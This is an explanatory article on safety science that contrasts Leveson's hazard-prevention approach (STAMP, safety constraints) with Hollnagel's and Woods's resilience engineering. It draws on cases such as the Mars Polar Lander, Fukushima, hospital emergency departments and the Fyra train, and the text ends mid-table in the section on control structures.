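# Resilience engineering and the prevention of hazardous states

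## What is a hazardous state, and how does preventing one differ from recovering from one?

Resilience engineering is the study of how organisations and the technical systems they run keep working when conditions change or something unexpected happens. It is part of safety science, the field concerned with why accidents happen and how to make them rarer. Its best-known theorists, Erik Hollnagel and David Woods, came to it from research on how people work with complex machines.

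System safety, a branch of engineering older than resilience engineering, starts from the states of a system that can lead to harm. Its practitioners list these states, then design and run the system to keep it out of them. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, adapted this approach to modern software with STAMP, an accident model that treats accidents as a loss of control over a system's behaviour.

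The two schools overlap, but they set different priorities when money and time are short. A chemical company may have to choose between redesigning a valve and training an emergency crew. Governments that write rules for autonomous AI systems face a similar choice.

### Where the two schools came from

System safety developed around American military aircraft and ballistic missiles in the 1950s. Until then, engineers had largely learned by trial and error, flying a machine, fixing what broke and flying it again. The textbook chapter *The History of System Safety* calls this "fly-fix-fly" and explains why it was unacceptable for nuclear weapons or space travel, where the first accident could do too much harm. Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, names C. O. Miller, Jerome Lederer and Willie Hammer among the pioneers. She reports that investigators traced a large percentage of the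 early aerospace accidents to deficiencies in design, operations and management. The US Department of Defense (DoD) turned the practice into a military standard, MIL-STD-882, in 1969. A later version, DoD's *MIL-STD-882A* (1977), required a safety programme to identify a system's hazards and make sure that adequate measures eliminated or controlled them.

Resilience engineering is about half a century younger, and its researchers held their first symposium in 2004. *Resilience Engineering* (Herrera, Praetorius and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field's first twenty years, describes it as partly a critique of accident models in which one event causes the next in a straight line. In 2006 Hollnagel, Woods and Leveson edited the book that set out the new field, *Resilience Engineering: Concepts and Precepts*. In its *Prologue*, Woods and Hollnagel complained, as a missile engineer could have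 in the 1950s, that hindsight had always dominated safety work, because companies and regulators act on accidents that have already happened.

### Losses and hazardous states

The aim of prevention is to avoid losses. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a manual for the hazard analysis method based on STAMP, defines a loss as an outcome that involves something of value to a system's stakeholders and that they find unacceptable. Losses include death, injury, pollution, a failed mission and a leak of sensitive information. They can also be quite specific. For a spacecraft bound for an icy moon, one listed loss was that a future mission might find organisms from Earth there and mistake them for native life.

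A hazardous state, or hazard, is a system state that will lead to a loss under some worst-case conditions in the system's environment. If a chemical plant releases toxic gas while the wind is blowing away from the nearest town, the gas may harm nobody, but the plant was still in a hazardous state because a different wind would have carried the gas into the town. Engineers commonly call such an episode an incident.

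The definition is narrower than the everyday sense of "something that could cause harm". Nearly every state of a useful machine could cause harm in some circumstances, including an aircraft in flight. Leveson and Thomas therefore add that a hazard must be a state the system never has to enter in order to do its job. An airline's planes have to fly, but they never have to come closer together than the minimum separation, so only the latter is a hazard. A hazard must also describe the system as a whole, so "brake failure" is only a possible cause of one. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, defines a hazard more loosely as "a state for which there are conditions under which a loss can occur", and gives a runaway chemical reaction as an example. That wording alone would count an aircraft in flight as a hazard, so the handbook's extra test is still needed.

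What counts as a hazard depends on where the analyst draws the system's boundary. The designers of a chemical plant control its valves and tanks but not the wind or the location of houses, so for them the hazard is an uncontrolled release. A local government that can zone land and plan evacuations is dealing with a larger system, which has more hazards and more ways to act on them. Leveson calls the choice of boundary arbitrary. She says that no tool exists for identifying hazards and that there is no right or wrong set of them, only a set that the stakeholders agree to avoid. Her *Safety-III*, a paper on healthcare, lists hospital-acquired infections as hazards, although most patients would already count an infection as a loss. The definition is workable, but it helps prevent only the hazardous states that somebody has identified.

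### Why a reliable system can be unsafe

Engineers have often tried to make systems safe by making their parts reliable. Leveson argues that this confuses safety with reliability. A component or system fails when it cannot perform its intended function, as defined by its requirements. Its reliability is the probability that it keeps meeting those requirements over time, under given conditions. If a driver brakes too late and hits the car in front, the brakes have not failed, because they were not designed to stop a car in that distance.

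The Mars Polar Lander was lost even though its legs behaved normally. The spacecraft was meant to slow its descent with engines and shut them off as soon as sensitive sensors on its legs detected touchdown. The legs normally produced spurious signals as they unfolded, but nobody had included this in the software requirements, perhaps because the software was not supposed to be running at that point. The programmers had started it early to even out the load on the processor. The software treated the signals as a landing and shut down the engines while the lander was still 40 metres up.

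Having the engines off at 40 metres is a hazardous state, and no part had to fail to produce it. The legs, sensors and software all met their specifications. Greater reliability would not have helped, since a backup computer with the same software would also have cut the engines. Leveson reserves the word "failure" for parts that do not meet their specifications, although one could also say that the design failed. Her narrower usage is useful because engineers who look only for broken parts will miss cases like this one.

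A component can also fail without creating a hazard. Old railway signals had a weighted arm that dropped to the stop position if the control cable broke, so the trains were safe even though the signal had failed. Leveson concludes that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety, but accepts that broken components still cause many accidents.

Resilience engineers use "failure" in yet another sense. According to the publisher's summary of *Resilience Engineering: Concepts and Precepts*, failure results from the adaptations people must make to cope with a complex world, and is not a breakdown or malfunction. The two schools agree here more than their terms suggest, since neither starts by looking for a broken component.

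### Three places to act

Under these definitions, an accident progresses from a safe state to a hazardous state and then, if environmental conditions are unfavorable, to a loss. People can intervene at three points in this progression.

| Place to act | Aim | Two aircraft | A chemical plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before entry | Stay out of the hazardous state | Air traffic controllers keep the planes apart | Operators keep the chemicals contained |
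| Between entry and loss | Leave the hazardous state, or limit what follows from it | A warning sounds and the pilots turn away | Sensors detect the release and residents leave |
| After loss | Treat the harm and restore function | Rescuers reach survivors and flights resume | Doctors treat the injured and crews clean up |

Leveson and Thomas write requirements both for preventing a hazard and for preventing a loss once the hazard has occurred. The first kind states the opposite of the hazard, for example that aircraft must keep the minimum separation. The second kind is conditional. If aircraft do come too close, something must detect this and keep them from colliding. A single device may need both kinds. In Leveson's example of automated train doors, the doorway must be clear before a door begins to close, and a door that meets an obstruction must open again.

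The word "recovery" can refer to action after a hazardous state begins or after a loss occurs, which causes much confusion. Leveson uses recovering from a hazard to mean getting out of it before anyone is hurt. In the early years of resilience engineering, as Herrera and colleagues recount, resilience meant an organisation's ability to keep or regain a stable state and carry on during or after a major mishap, which may well be after the loss. (Hollnagel's later definition also includes adjustment before a disturbance.) A hospital can therefore be said to recover both when it notices a wrong connection and undoes it within a minute, and when it reopens its operating theatres a week after a patient died. Anyone who praises a system for recovering well should say which kind of recovery they mean.

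### The order of preference

Engineers rank the places where they can act against a hazard, and Leveson explains the ranking with a hospital example. A patient may depend on separate tubes for medication, oxygen and nutrition, and the hazard is that somebody connects a tube to the wrong line.

The best remedy is for manufacturers to make the wrong connection impossible by giving each kind of tube a connector that does not fit the others. Aircraft builders similarly use male and female connectors to prevent wiring mistakes. Even a tired nurse on a night shift then cannot join the wrong tubes. These connectors are somewhat less convenient than universal ones, which are also cheaper and more efficient.

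If a hospital will not pay that price, it can adopt policies and working practices that will probably reduce misconnections but not eliminate them. Leveson points out that the harm from the remaining cases may cost more in the long run than the special connectors would have.

The last remedy is to detect a wrong connection and reverse it before it does serious harm. She ranks this lowest because the patient is already in danger when it begins to work. Her example illustrates the ranking but does not test it, because she gives no figures for how often misconnections occur or how many each remedy would stop.

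The US military ranks measures slightly differently. *MIL-STD-882C*, the 1993 version of its standard, puts design for minimum risk first, followed by safety devices, warning devices, and finally procedures and training. AcqNotes' *System Safety*, a guide to the current version, describes such a list as running in order of decreasing effectiveness. Both rankings begin with design, but the military list places warnings above procedures, whereas in Leveson's example the procedure outranks detection and reversal. The two rankings seem to use different criteria. Leveson's favours whatever acts earliest in the sequence of the accident. The military one appears to favour measures that rely less on people doing the right thing, and a rule that a nurse must remember is weak by that criterion even though it acts before the hazard arises. Anyone who cites an order of preference for an alarm or a checklist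 therefore has to specify which ranking they are using.

### Why do both

Despite the ranking, a hospital with good connectors still needs detection. Leveson advises that the safest solution is usually to try to prevent the hazard and also to provide a way to reverse it before a loss. Procedures don't prevent every misconnection, so somebody has to catch the rest. Designers also make mistakes, systems behave in ways nobody anticipated, and conditions change after the design is finished, so a measure that once kept the system out of danger may stop doing so. If overconfident designers left operators no means to intervene, the first unexpected event can lead to a loss.

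It is also risky to rely only on reversing a hazardous state. Leveson divides this kind of active protection into four steps: detecting the dangerous condition, measuring it, interpreting the measurement and responding. All four must be completed before the loss occurs. A wrongly connected tube may leave very little time for this, and the protection fails if any step is missed.

Recovery before a loss therefore needs separate preparation. Leveson, drawing on the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, sets three conditions for it. The people or machines in charge must be able to detect a hazardous state or something that leads to one. They must get accurate information about the system while there is still time to use it. For example, a nurse must learn of a bad reaction to a drug while its effects are still reversible. They must also have an action available that moves the system out of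 danger. Her simplest example is the "undo" button in a software application.

All three are matters of design, and skill cannot make up for their absence. At the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, the tsunami flooded electrical equipment that the designers had placed in the basement. The operators were highly trained and tried to respond, but without power they lost the instruments that showed what was happening in the reactors and much of their ability to intervene.

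## What do Hollnagel and Woods mean by resilience?

The Fukushima operators improvised to restore some of their instruments, powering control room equipment with batteries from vehicles around the site. They also divided the work so that older colleagues received more radiation than younger ones. *Resilience and Resilience Engineering in Health Care* (Fairbanks, Wears and colleagues, 2014) gives their response as an example of resilience, although three of the reactors still melted down.

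Hollnagel and Woods wrote that paper with others, and it opens with a definition they share. A system is resilient if it can adjust how it works before, during or after an event, expected or not, and so sustain the operations it has to perform. They reached this definition from different starting points, and in their own writing they use "resilience" to mean rather different things.

### How Hollnagel's definition changed

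Hollnagel started from an early definition of resilience as keeping or regaining "a dynamically stable state", given in the 2006 book *Resilience Engineering: Concepts and Precepts*. People hold such a state steady by constant correction, as a cyclist stays upright. The definition covers continuous stress as well as major mishaps. On his web page *Resilience Engineering*, Hollnagel later criticized it for contrasting a working system with a broken one and for considering only threats and stress.

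Hollnagel replaced that definition in stages. *Minding the Gaps* (2008), a paper on hospitals by Nemeth, Wears and colleagues, including Hollnagel and Woods, defines resilience as adjusting "prior to, during, or following changes and disturbances". Hollnagel's chapter *The four cornerstones of resilience engineering* has nearly the same wording. Both texts still mention major mishaps and continuous stress. Hollnagel dropped these in *Resilience Engineering in Practice* (dated 2010 by Hollnagel and 2011 in most citations), and the purpose became to "sustain required operations under both expected and unexpected conditions". He has since added opportunities to the events that a system must adjust to.

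The words "prior to" mean that resilience includes prevention as well as recovery. If a chemical company expects a hot summer and fits extra cooling to its tanks in spring, it has adjusted before a disturbance and kept the tanks out of a hazardous state. This is resilience under every version of Hollnagel's definition since 2008. Only his 2006 wording might support reading resilience as recovery alone, and even that included keeping a stable state as well as regaining one.

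Hollnagel's other changes moved the definition away from safety. A plant that leaks toxic gas while the wind blows away from the town may meet its production targets all week, and so "sustain required operations" in a hazardous state. The definition does not specify which operations are required or who decides. Hollnagel wants this breadth because he writes of dissociating resilience from safety altogether, and argues that an organisation unable to use opportunities is, in the long run, not much better off than one unable to respond to threats. Under his later definition, an engineer can infer that a resilient system is safe only if safety is counted among the required operations.

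### Ordinary work and Safety-II

The definition rests on Hollnagel's view that things go wrong in more or less the same way as they go right. People do what seems right to them at the time, and it usually works. He quotes the physicist Ernst Mach, who wrote that knowledge and error flow from the same mental sources and that only success distinguishes them.

An equipment breakdown that Fairbanks and colleagues describe shows what he means. During a busy shift in an emergency department, the automatic drug-dispensing cabinets froze and displayed a message about a printer they did not have. A patient with severely narrowed airways needed an inhaler at once, and nurses found an unused one among medicines waiting to go back into stock. When a pharmacist could not restart the cabinets, doctors wrote drug orders on slips of paper. Two runners took the slips to the pharmacy and brought back the drugs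 until the cabinets worked again, more than 45 minutes later.

In the hospital's design, staff take drugs from a cabinet that records each withdrawal. Resilience engineers call this "work as imagined", which is how the people who design, manage or regulate a job picture it. "Work as done" is what people actually do, and in this department it included keeping small private stashes of medicine. An auditor following the written procedure might well have confiscated them.

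Hollnagel thinks the gap exists because no procedure can specify every condition in advance. In his 2010 lecture *Resilience Engineering*, he says that people must therefore always adjust what they do to current demands, and that their adjustments are approximate because time and resources are finite. They can't be as quick and as careful as possible at once, a problem he calls the efficiency-thoroughness trade-off and wrote about in his 2009 book *The ETTO Principle*. The emergency staff gave up the usual accounting of drugs to get them faster. If a pharmacist had misread a handwritten dose, an investigator would probably have called the paper slips an error, although the staff would have had the same reasons for using them.

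It is less clear how far the claim extends. *Resilience times four* (2015), a review of *Resilience Engineering in Practice*, says there is no fundamental difference between performance that leads to failure and performance that leads to success. In his lecture, Hollnagel makes a milder claim and accepts that failures and malfunctions explain some adverse events. The milder claim is easier to defend, because a cracked weld differs from a sound one before anyone knows the outcome, and an inspector can find the crack.

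Hollnagel's distinction between Safety-I and Safety-II follows from this reasoning. Under Safety-I, a system is safe when few things go wrong, so managers study accidents and constrain people's behaviour with rules, procedures and barriers. Under Safety-II, a system is safe when many things go right, so managers study everyday work and strengthen the abilities that make it succeed. If one operation in ten thousand ends badly, managers following Safety-I focus on that one, while those following Safety-II also study the other 9,999.

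His best argument for the change is that people can learn more easily from everyday work than from serious accidents. To learn from events, people need many of them, with enough in common to generalise from, and feedback on whether the lesson was right. Serious accidents are rare and differ from one another, whereas everyday work is constant and much the same from day to day, so an organisation can try a change and soon find out whether it helped. The argument is weaker for rare catastrophes, because a thousand uneventful days may contain little sign of the conditions that produce one. Critics cited by Herrera and colleagues add that nobody can study what goes well without understanding what goes wrong.

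Supporters of Safety-II usually present it as a complement to Safety-I. But Hollnagel's lecture contains the sentence "Safety is achieved by improvements rather than by constraints", while Leveson bases her whole approach on constraints.

### The four potentials

If resilience is something an organisation does, managers need to know which abilities to build. Hollnagel names four, which he first called "cornerstones" and later "potentials". The questions below come from his lecture, and the hospital examples come from Fairbanks and colleagues.

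| Potential | What people must know | A question for managers | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respond | What to do | For which events is a response ready, and how long can staff keep it up? | Junior doctors take on more authority when patients flood in |
| Monitor | What to look for | How many indicators give warning in advance, and how many only record the past? | A coordinator tracks which operating theatres are in use and for how long |
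| Learn | What has happened | Do lessons come from successes as well as failures? | Repeated bombings teach a hospital how to receive casualties |
| Anticipate | What to expect | How far ahead is the organisation willing to look? | Staff set up drug runners early because they expect a long breakdown |

The potentials depend on one another, and Hollnagel grades organisations by how many they combine. One that only monitors and responds will always be reacting. It may survive for a time, but it fails if events arrive faster than it can deal with them, and he does not consider it really resilient. Learning lets an organisation correct what it watches for and how it reacts. Anticipation lets it act before events happen, though the prediction may be wrong and the effort wasted. He gives the highest grade to organisations that also anticipate how the world will respond to their own changes and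 how those responses will affect the changes.

Herrera and colleagues report that Hollnagel based the list on pragmatic reasoning rather than empirical data, and that in 2017 he considered adding the potentials to plan, communicate and adapt. To apply the list, consultants and researchers use the Resilience Analysis Grid, a set of questions on each potential that they rewrite for each industry. The answers describe an organisation at one moment.

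### FRAM: how small variations combine

If people adjust their work in the same way on good days and bad ones, those adjustments alone don't explain why some days end in disaster. Hollnagel argues that ordinary variations sometimes combine to cause one. Analysts can use his Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) to look for such combinations before or after an accident.

The Functional Resonance Analysis Method has four principles. The first is that successes and failures have the same kind of origin, and the second is that people's adjustments are approximate. The third is that outcomes can be emergent, meaning that they arise from several activities together and can't be traced to one faulty part. The fourth is functional resonance. Just as small, well-timed pushes can send a child's swing high, normal variations in several activities can reinforce one another until one activity varies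 far more than anybody expected.

The unit of a FRAM analysis is a function, which is something that people or machines do, such as "grease the screw". The analyst describes each function by six aspects and draws it as a hexagon with a letter at each corner:

- **Input** is what starts the function or what the function transforms.
- **Output** is the result.
- **Precondition** is what must be true before the function can begin.
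- **Resource** is what it needs or uses up.
- **Control** is what guides or supervises it, such as a procedure.
- **Time** is any limit on when it happens or how long it takes.

A line joins two functions wherever the output of one supplies an aspect of another. Next, the analyst asks how each output might vary in practice, for example by being late or imprecise, and follows the lines to see where variations could combine. Finally, the analyst looks for ways to damp the dangerous combinations.

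One diagram in Hollnagel's lecture covers the jackscrew that moves an airliner's horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Alaska Airlines Flight 261 crashed in January 2000, killing all 88 people on board, after the thread of the nut on its jackscrew wore away. The diagram includes functions for greasing the screw, checking its "end play" (the looseness that shows how worn the thread is) and replacing it. For greasing, the grease and the mechanics' hours are resources, the maintenance procedure is a control, and the approved interval between greasings is classed as time. The output, a well-greased screw, affects how fast the thread wears and therefore how often it needs checking.

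Two changes that are each acceptable alone can together cause a failure, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose that a well-greased thread loses 1 unit of metal per 1,000 flying hours and fails once it has lost 30. Mechanics check it every 5,000 hours and replace the part if the loss has reached 10 units. In the worst case, a check finds a loss of just under 10 units, and the loss reaches about 15 by the next check. If the airline greases the thread less often and wear rises to 3 units per 1,000 hours, the worst case becomes 25, which is still safe. If it keeps the original greasing schedule but doubles the time between checks, the worst case is 20. If it makes both changes, the worst case is 40, so the thread can fail before the next check.

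An engineer could find the same danger with ordinary arithmetic if someone thought to put the two intervals in one calculation. FRAM helps by making analysts connect, in the diagram, jobs that different people plan and approve. It gives no probabilities, and the result depends on which functions and variations the analyst thinks to include. It is as much a method of prevention as of recovery, because a thread worn past its limit is a hazardous state and the diagram shows one way it can arise.

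### Woods's four meanings of resilience

Woods has tried to narrow his definition, whereas Hollnagel kept widening his own. In *Essential Characteristics of Resilience*, his chapter in the 2006 book, Woods points out that all systems adapt, though sometimes slowly, so resilience cannot simply mean adaptability. He reserves the word for how well a system handles disruptions that its existing ways of adapting cannot cover.

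By 2015 so many people were using the word "resilience" that Woods sorted its meanings into four in *Four concepts for resilience and the implications for the future of resilience engineering*. Rebound is the return to normal after a shock, as when an electricity company's crews put fallen lines back up after a storm. Robustness is the ability to withstand a wider range of well-understood disturbances, for example by using stronger poles. Graceful extensibility is the ability to stretch when an event exceeds what the company prepared for, perhaps by borrowing crews from its neighbours and deciding which customers can wait. Sustained adaptability is the ability to keep adapting over many years as the climate, the technology and the customers change.

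Woods considers rebound too narrow because it describes the result but not what produced it. Whether the crews restore power in a day depends on the spare parts, skills and agreements they had before the storm. Woods's central point in *Resilience is a Verb* (2018) is that a system must be "poised to adapt", with the potential to change its plans already in place. In an interview with the magazine *Increment*, he gave an example from early 2020, when the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was sending hospitals new guidance on Covid-19 several times a day. Many hospital systems could not keep up, but emergency rooms were better prepared because they deal with rapid change all the time.

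Robustness is limited in a different way, because it works only for disturbances that somebody has modelled, and effort spent on these can leave a system more exposed to others. Woods cites a 2000 finding by Jean Carlson and John Doyle that highly optimised systems withstand the disturbances they were designed for but are fragile to unexpected ones and to design flaws. The kinds of resilience can also compete for money. In *Practical Applications of Woods' Four Resilience Concepts*, the Energy Academic Group at the US Naval Postgraduate School notes that composite power poles are more robust than wooden ones but cost more and make the line harder to restore.

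In these terms, the tube connectors that Leveson prefers are a robust solution. They stop every wrong connection that their designers thought of, but not dangers that nobody foresaw. Connectors are still worth using, but this limit is a reason to want other protection as well. Woods objects to calling robustness resilience because an organisation that is only robust may believe it is ready for surprises.

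Woods fears brittleness, a sudden collapse in performance when events push a system beyond what it can handle. In slides for a talk, he says that a system can be both reliable and brittle, much as Leveson argues that one can be reliable and unsafe. In the abstract of his lecture *The Discovery of Graceful Extensibility Reframes the Pursuit of Autonomy*, he traces his warnings about brittle autonomous systems back to 1987 and complains that engineers keep expecting the next advance in AI to remove the problem.

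### The theory of graceful extensibility

In 2018 Woods published a theory of how organisations, teams and people avoid brittleness. It assumes that resources are always finite and that change never stops. He uses these assumptions to derive ten general claims, which he calls "proto-theorems". He states them in words, without formal proofs or equations.

The first group concerns a single unit, such as a nurse, a fire brigade or a company. Every unit can handle only a certain range of demands, and Woods calls the part of that range still available the unit's capacity for manoeuvre. If a brigade has ten fire engines and seven are at a warehouse fire, it has three left for other calls. A unit that has used up its capacity is saturated. A commander has to manage the risk of saturation, which Woods (2016), in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, defines by comparing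 the remaining capacity with what current and coming events will need. With three engines left, the risk is therefore higher in a drought, when more fires are likely, than on a wet night.

Some events will always exceed a unit's normal range, so the unit needs a way to extend that range and must start doing so early. A fire commander who waits until the need for more engines is certain has waited too long, because engines take time to arrive. Brigades therefore try to keep a reserve even at a large fire.

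The second group of statements is about help from neighbouring units. No unit can always have enough capacity by itself, so whether it copes depends on what the units around it do as it approaches saturation. Woods recommends what he calls reciprocity, following the political economist Elinor Ostrom's work on cooperation. One unit gives up some of its limited time or staff to help another, trusting that the other will do the same when their positions are reversed. The helping unit is worse off at first, so a manager whose bonus depends only on their own department's figures has a reason to refuse. Woods also thinks that strict pressure to follow rules makes people less willing to help or take the initiative. He accepts that too much initiative can lead groups to act on their own and get in each other's way.

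The remaining statements are about limits on knowledge. Each unit sees only part of the situation from its position, so people need to compare views. They also tend to misjudge how much they can handle, usually by overestimating it. A unit needs both its everyday capacity and the ability to stretch beyond it, but money spent on one is not available for the other. For example, a hospital that keeps every bed full is efficient but has less ability to take extra patients in an emergency.

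Woods describes three ways in which adaptation breaks down. In one, groups work at cross-purposes, as when two fire crews' hoses drive the flames towards each other. In another, an organisation gets stuck in an approach that used to work. He gives the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* as an example, because NASA's managers discounted evidence that the shuttle was operating well outside its limits.

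In the third breakdown, decompensation, a system compensates for a growing problem until it no longer can. This is harder to see coming because the compensation hides the problem. For example, if ice builds up on one wing of an aircraft, the autopilot can keep the wings level by applying more and more correction, so the flight looks normal to the pilots. When the autopilot reaches its limit and disconnects, the aircraft suddenly rolls hard to one side, and the pilots have very little time to respond. They needed to know how much correction the autopilot was applying, which they couldn't tell from the level wings.

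People conceal difficulties in the same way. Woods's "fluency law" holds that well-adapted work looks easy, which hides the difficulties that skilled staff are overcoming. A manager may then cut the resources that make the work look easy. Woods and the physician Richard Cook use the wartime soldiers' slang SNAFU ("situation normal, all fouled up") for the usual state of large systems, and call coping with it "SNAFU catching". Woods has studied this at companies that run large websites, where outages and near-outages are common. Some of their engineers accept small failures even at busy times and review each one afterwards without assigning blame. The next failure will probably be different, so they want to learn the general skill of handling failures.

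*Graceful extensibility in asset management* (Moerman, Schraagen and colleagues, 2021) compares all ten statements with one well-documented failure, the high-speed Fyra V250 train between Amsterdam and Brussels. The train entered service on 9 December 2012, years late. The operators withdrew every V250 on 17 January 2013, after one train lost a base plate because of ice and others kept breaking down. The operators had cancelled the older service on the route when the new one started, so they had no replacement service and, in Woods's terms, had already given up their capacity for manoeuvre.

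The researchers coded reports, videos and internal memos from the project and found most of the patterns the theory predicts. Legal contracts discouraged the railway companies and the manufacturer from helping one another, the manufacturer did not share everything it knew about defects, and managers were too optimistic at every stage. However, nobody on the project had used anything like the idea of capacity for manoeuvre. This does little to weaken the theory, since a limit can exist without anyone measuring it. The patterns they did find do not support the theory very strongly, because the researchers chose the case as a failure of adaptation and had no successful train project to compare it with. Some of the theory's statements, such as "all units have limits", are also so general that they would fit almost any project.

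### An emergency department in "free fall"

A case from Nemeth and colleagues illustrates these ideas through one evening in a very large hospital department. The department had separate areas for different kinds of patient, and the events took place in its 5-bed trauma unit and 21-bed acute care unit.

At 15:00, as the evening shift began, the department was holding 43 "boarders", admitted patients for whom the hospital had no bed upstairs. Twenty-eight were in an area reserved for boarders, and the other 15 were in the acute care areas and the hallway. Boarders on ventilators occupied all four of the acute unit's critical care bays, so the staff had no free place for a new critically ill patient.

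During the change of shift, an ambulance brought in a critically ill patient. Over the next four hours, five more arrived who needed ventilators and other intensive treatment, along with many who were seriously ill, some with chest pain that suggested a heart attack. The staff looked for more space and equipment, as they did on any busy day. They filled every treatment space and temporary stretcher place.

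When the stretchers ran out, staff put new patients in chairs near the nursing station. The area became so crowded that it was hard to move. Each new critical patient needed a space with particular equipment, so staff had to move somebody else out at very short notice. They decided to treat only life-threatening illness. By this point they no longer knew how many patients they had or what was wrong with them, a feeling they later described as "free fall".

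By about 22:00 they had regained control. They knew which patients were present and where they were, and had at least a vague idea of each one's problem. The department returned to normal. Nemeth and colleagues know of no patient who came to harm.

The staff worked well beyond their normal range by giving up lesser goals to protect the most important one. Fairbanks and colleagues, who discuss the same case, add that individual staff members worked very autonomously, which saved the effort of coordinating with their usual superiors. They also admit that the care was not the best possible and that some of the methods were potentially hazardous.

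The department was in a hazardous state for hours. A patient with an undiagnosed heart attack could have been sitting in one of the chairs, and with worse luck would have died there. The staff got the department out of that state, apparently before a loss, although they would have had trouble noticing harm to patients they didn't know they had.

The department had first put patients in the hallway several years earlier, which Nemeth and colleagues call a resilient adaptation that had become part of normal operations. Woods's account of decompensation suggests a less flattering description, because the hallway let the hospital keep admitting more patients than it had beds for and used up space that the emergency department would need in a surge. Woods, R. J. Stephens and E. S. Patterson found in a study of boarding that hospital units protect themselves from saturation in ways that sometimes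 reduce other units' capacity. The emergency staff needed to be resilient that evening partly because the rest of the hospital had not helped them earlier.

A sudden disaster can be easier to handle. In the 2006 book, Cook and the researcher Christopher Nemeth described a hospital's response to a suicide bombing on a bus, and Fairbanks and colleagues summarise their account. More than 50 casualties went to hospital. Staff came to the emergency department from all over the building without waiting for orders, and took on jobs that were not their own. Senior clinicians treated patients in the arrival area, then sent them to other parts of the hospital. Everyone skipped most of the paperwork, which saved time but made it harder to identify and trace patients afterwards. Normal work resumed within a few hours.

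The hospital had dealt with similar attacks during the previous two years, so staff knew what to do, and they knew at once that a disaster had happened. The department in free fall had no such signal as patients arrived one after another. Nemeth and colleagues observe that health organisations are reluctant to reorganise completely without an unmistakable outside event. When demand builds slowly, monitoring the remaining capacity may matter more than courage or skill at the end.

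### Where they agree, and where they do not

Hollnagel and Woods both treat resilience as something people and organisations do, and Woods credits Hollnagel with saying so since the field began. Both think that the ability to do it has to exist before anyone needs it, and that written plans will never cover everything. Their lists of abilities share anticipating, being ready to respond and learning, but Woods's list, in *Resilience is a Verb*, has synchronising instead of monitoring. Synchronising means that people at different levels coordinate to keep pace with events. This difference probably reflects Woods's interest in networks of units, any of which can make things worse for the others.

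Hollnagel and Woods differ over how much "resilience" should cover. Hollnagel includes performance under expected conditions and the use of opportunities, so an airline that runs well on a quiet day is showing resilience. Woods uses the word for what happens near and beyond the limits of a system's normal range. He also defines resilience as the opposite of brittleness. Hollnagel wants to move away from defining it by contrast, and mentions "resilience versus brittleness" as one of the early debates the field should leave behind.

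Hollnagel and Woods both mean more than recovery, but the narrower sense persists, sometimes alongside their own. Cook and Nemeth's chapter on the bus bombing, *Taking Things in One's Stride*, defines resilience partly as a quick return to normal operation. The Australian Radiation Protection and Nuclear Safety Agency begins its guidance by calling resilience "the ability to bounce back", and a few lines later quotes Hollnagel's 2011 definition, which includes adjusting before a disturbance.

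Neither Hollnagel nor Woods tells organisations to stop preventing accidents. But Woods does object to managers who use prevention as an excuse to neglect SNAFU catching. In his account, they argue that breakdowns are rare, that past improvements have made them rarer, or that staff would have coped if they had followed the rules. He calls these arguments wrong "empirically, technically, and theoretically". That is too sweeping, since past improvements often do make breakdowns rarer. His stronger point is that a system can improve on average while the share of very large failures grows, so a good record does not show that it could cope with a surprise.

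Anyone who accepts this still has to decide how much spare capacity to pay for, and the theory so far offers little help. Woods proposes measuring the risk of saturation. In 2014, Fairbanks and colleagues, including Woods and Hollnagel, conceded that it was not yet possible to measure reliably how much resilience a system has or how that changes over time. A hospital director can see in next year's budget how much cutting ten beds would save, but has no comparable figure for the spare capacity lost.

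## How does Leveson explain accidents as a loss of control?

Leveson starts from a list of things that must not happen, such as a patient receiving a lethal dose of medicine. A hospital director can write such a list even without a figure for the value of spare beds. In Leveson's accident model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), each item becomes a condition that people or machines have to enforce, and accidents happen when they do not enforce it well enough.

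Leveson developed the model after becoming discouraged around 2000 that engineers' hard work on safety analyses seemed to have little effect on accidents. She concluded that they had the wrong picture of how accidents happen. They usually pictured a chain of events, such as moisture getting into a tank, the metal corroding and weakening, the tank bursting, and a fragment hitting somebody. They would then try to break the chain with thicker metal or a barrier. That works well for tanks, but Leveson thinks it works badly for systems full of software, where parts can cause harm together even when each does its job.

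STAMP replaces the chain with three ideas: safety constraints, a control structure and process models.

### Safety belongs to the whole system

Car ferries on the coast of Washington state once came to a standstill because of an anti-theft device that was working correctly. A local rental company had fitted its cars with the device, which disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off, as every car on a ferry does. When the ferries reached port, nobody could drive the rental cars off, and the crews had to wait for tow trucks. Leveson and Thomas point out that no part of the car had failed, and an engineer who tested the device in a car park would have approved it.

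Systems theorists call a property "emergent" if it arises from the way parts interact and does not exist in any part alone. Leveson argues in *A Systems-Theoretic Approach to Safety in Software-Intensive Systems* that safety is such a property. An engineer can measure how reliably a valve opens and closes, but can't say whether the valve is safe without knowing what flows through it and what it is connected to. For the same reason, she objects to standards that assign software a safety level regardless of where it will be used.

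Engineers can still learn a lot by studying parts separately. Leveson and Thomas accept that this is adequate when the parts work independently and behave the same alone as they do together, which was roughly true of many older machines.

### Safety constraints

If harm comes from interactions, designers have to control them. A safety constraint is a condition that the system's behaviour must satisfy, for example that the power must never be on while the access door to a high-voltage source is open. An electrician can enforce this constraint by running the circuit through the door, so that opening the door breaks the circuit. Alternatively, a computer can cut the power when a sensor detects that the door is open. The computer is more flexible and can work over long distances, but it can fail in many more ways.

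Designers turn a constraint on the whole system into narrower ones as they make decisions. Leveson's example is a chemical reactor that must stay below a certain temperature. The designers decide to cool it with a condenser, so water must flow into the condenser whenever catalyst enters the reactor. They then decide to have software operate the valves, so the software must keep the water valve open whenever the catalyst valve is open. A programmer who receives only this last rule can follow it without knowing any chemistry, but someone must have derived it correctly.

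Laws, company policies and self-interest can also enforce constraints. Leveson mentions one explanation of the 2009 financial crisis, that bankers had less personal reason to be careful once investment banks became public companies. The risk shifted to shareholders, who had little control over the bankers. If this is right, going public removed a safety control that nobody had recognized as one.

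### The control structure

Somebody has to enforce each constraint, and somebody else has to check that they do. Leveson draws these relationships as a hierarchy in which each level sends instructions to the one below and receives feedback from it. A simplified version for the operation of a regulated industry looks like this:

| Level | What it sends down | What it gets back |
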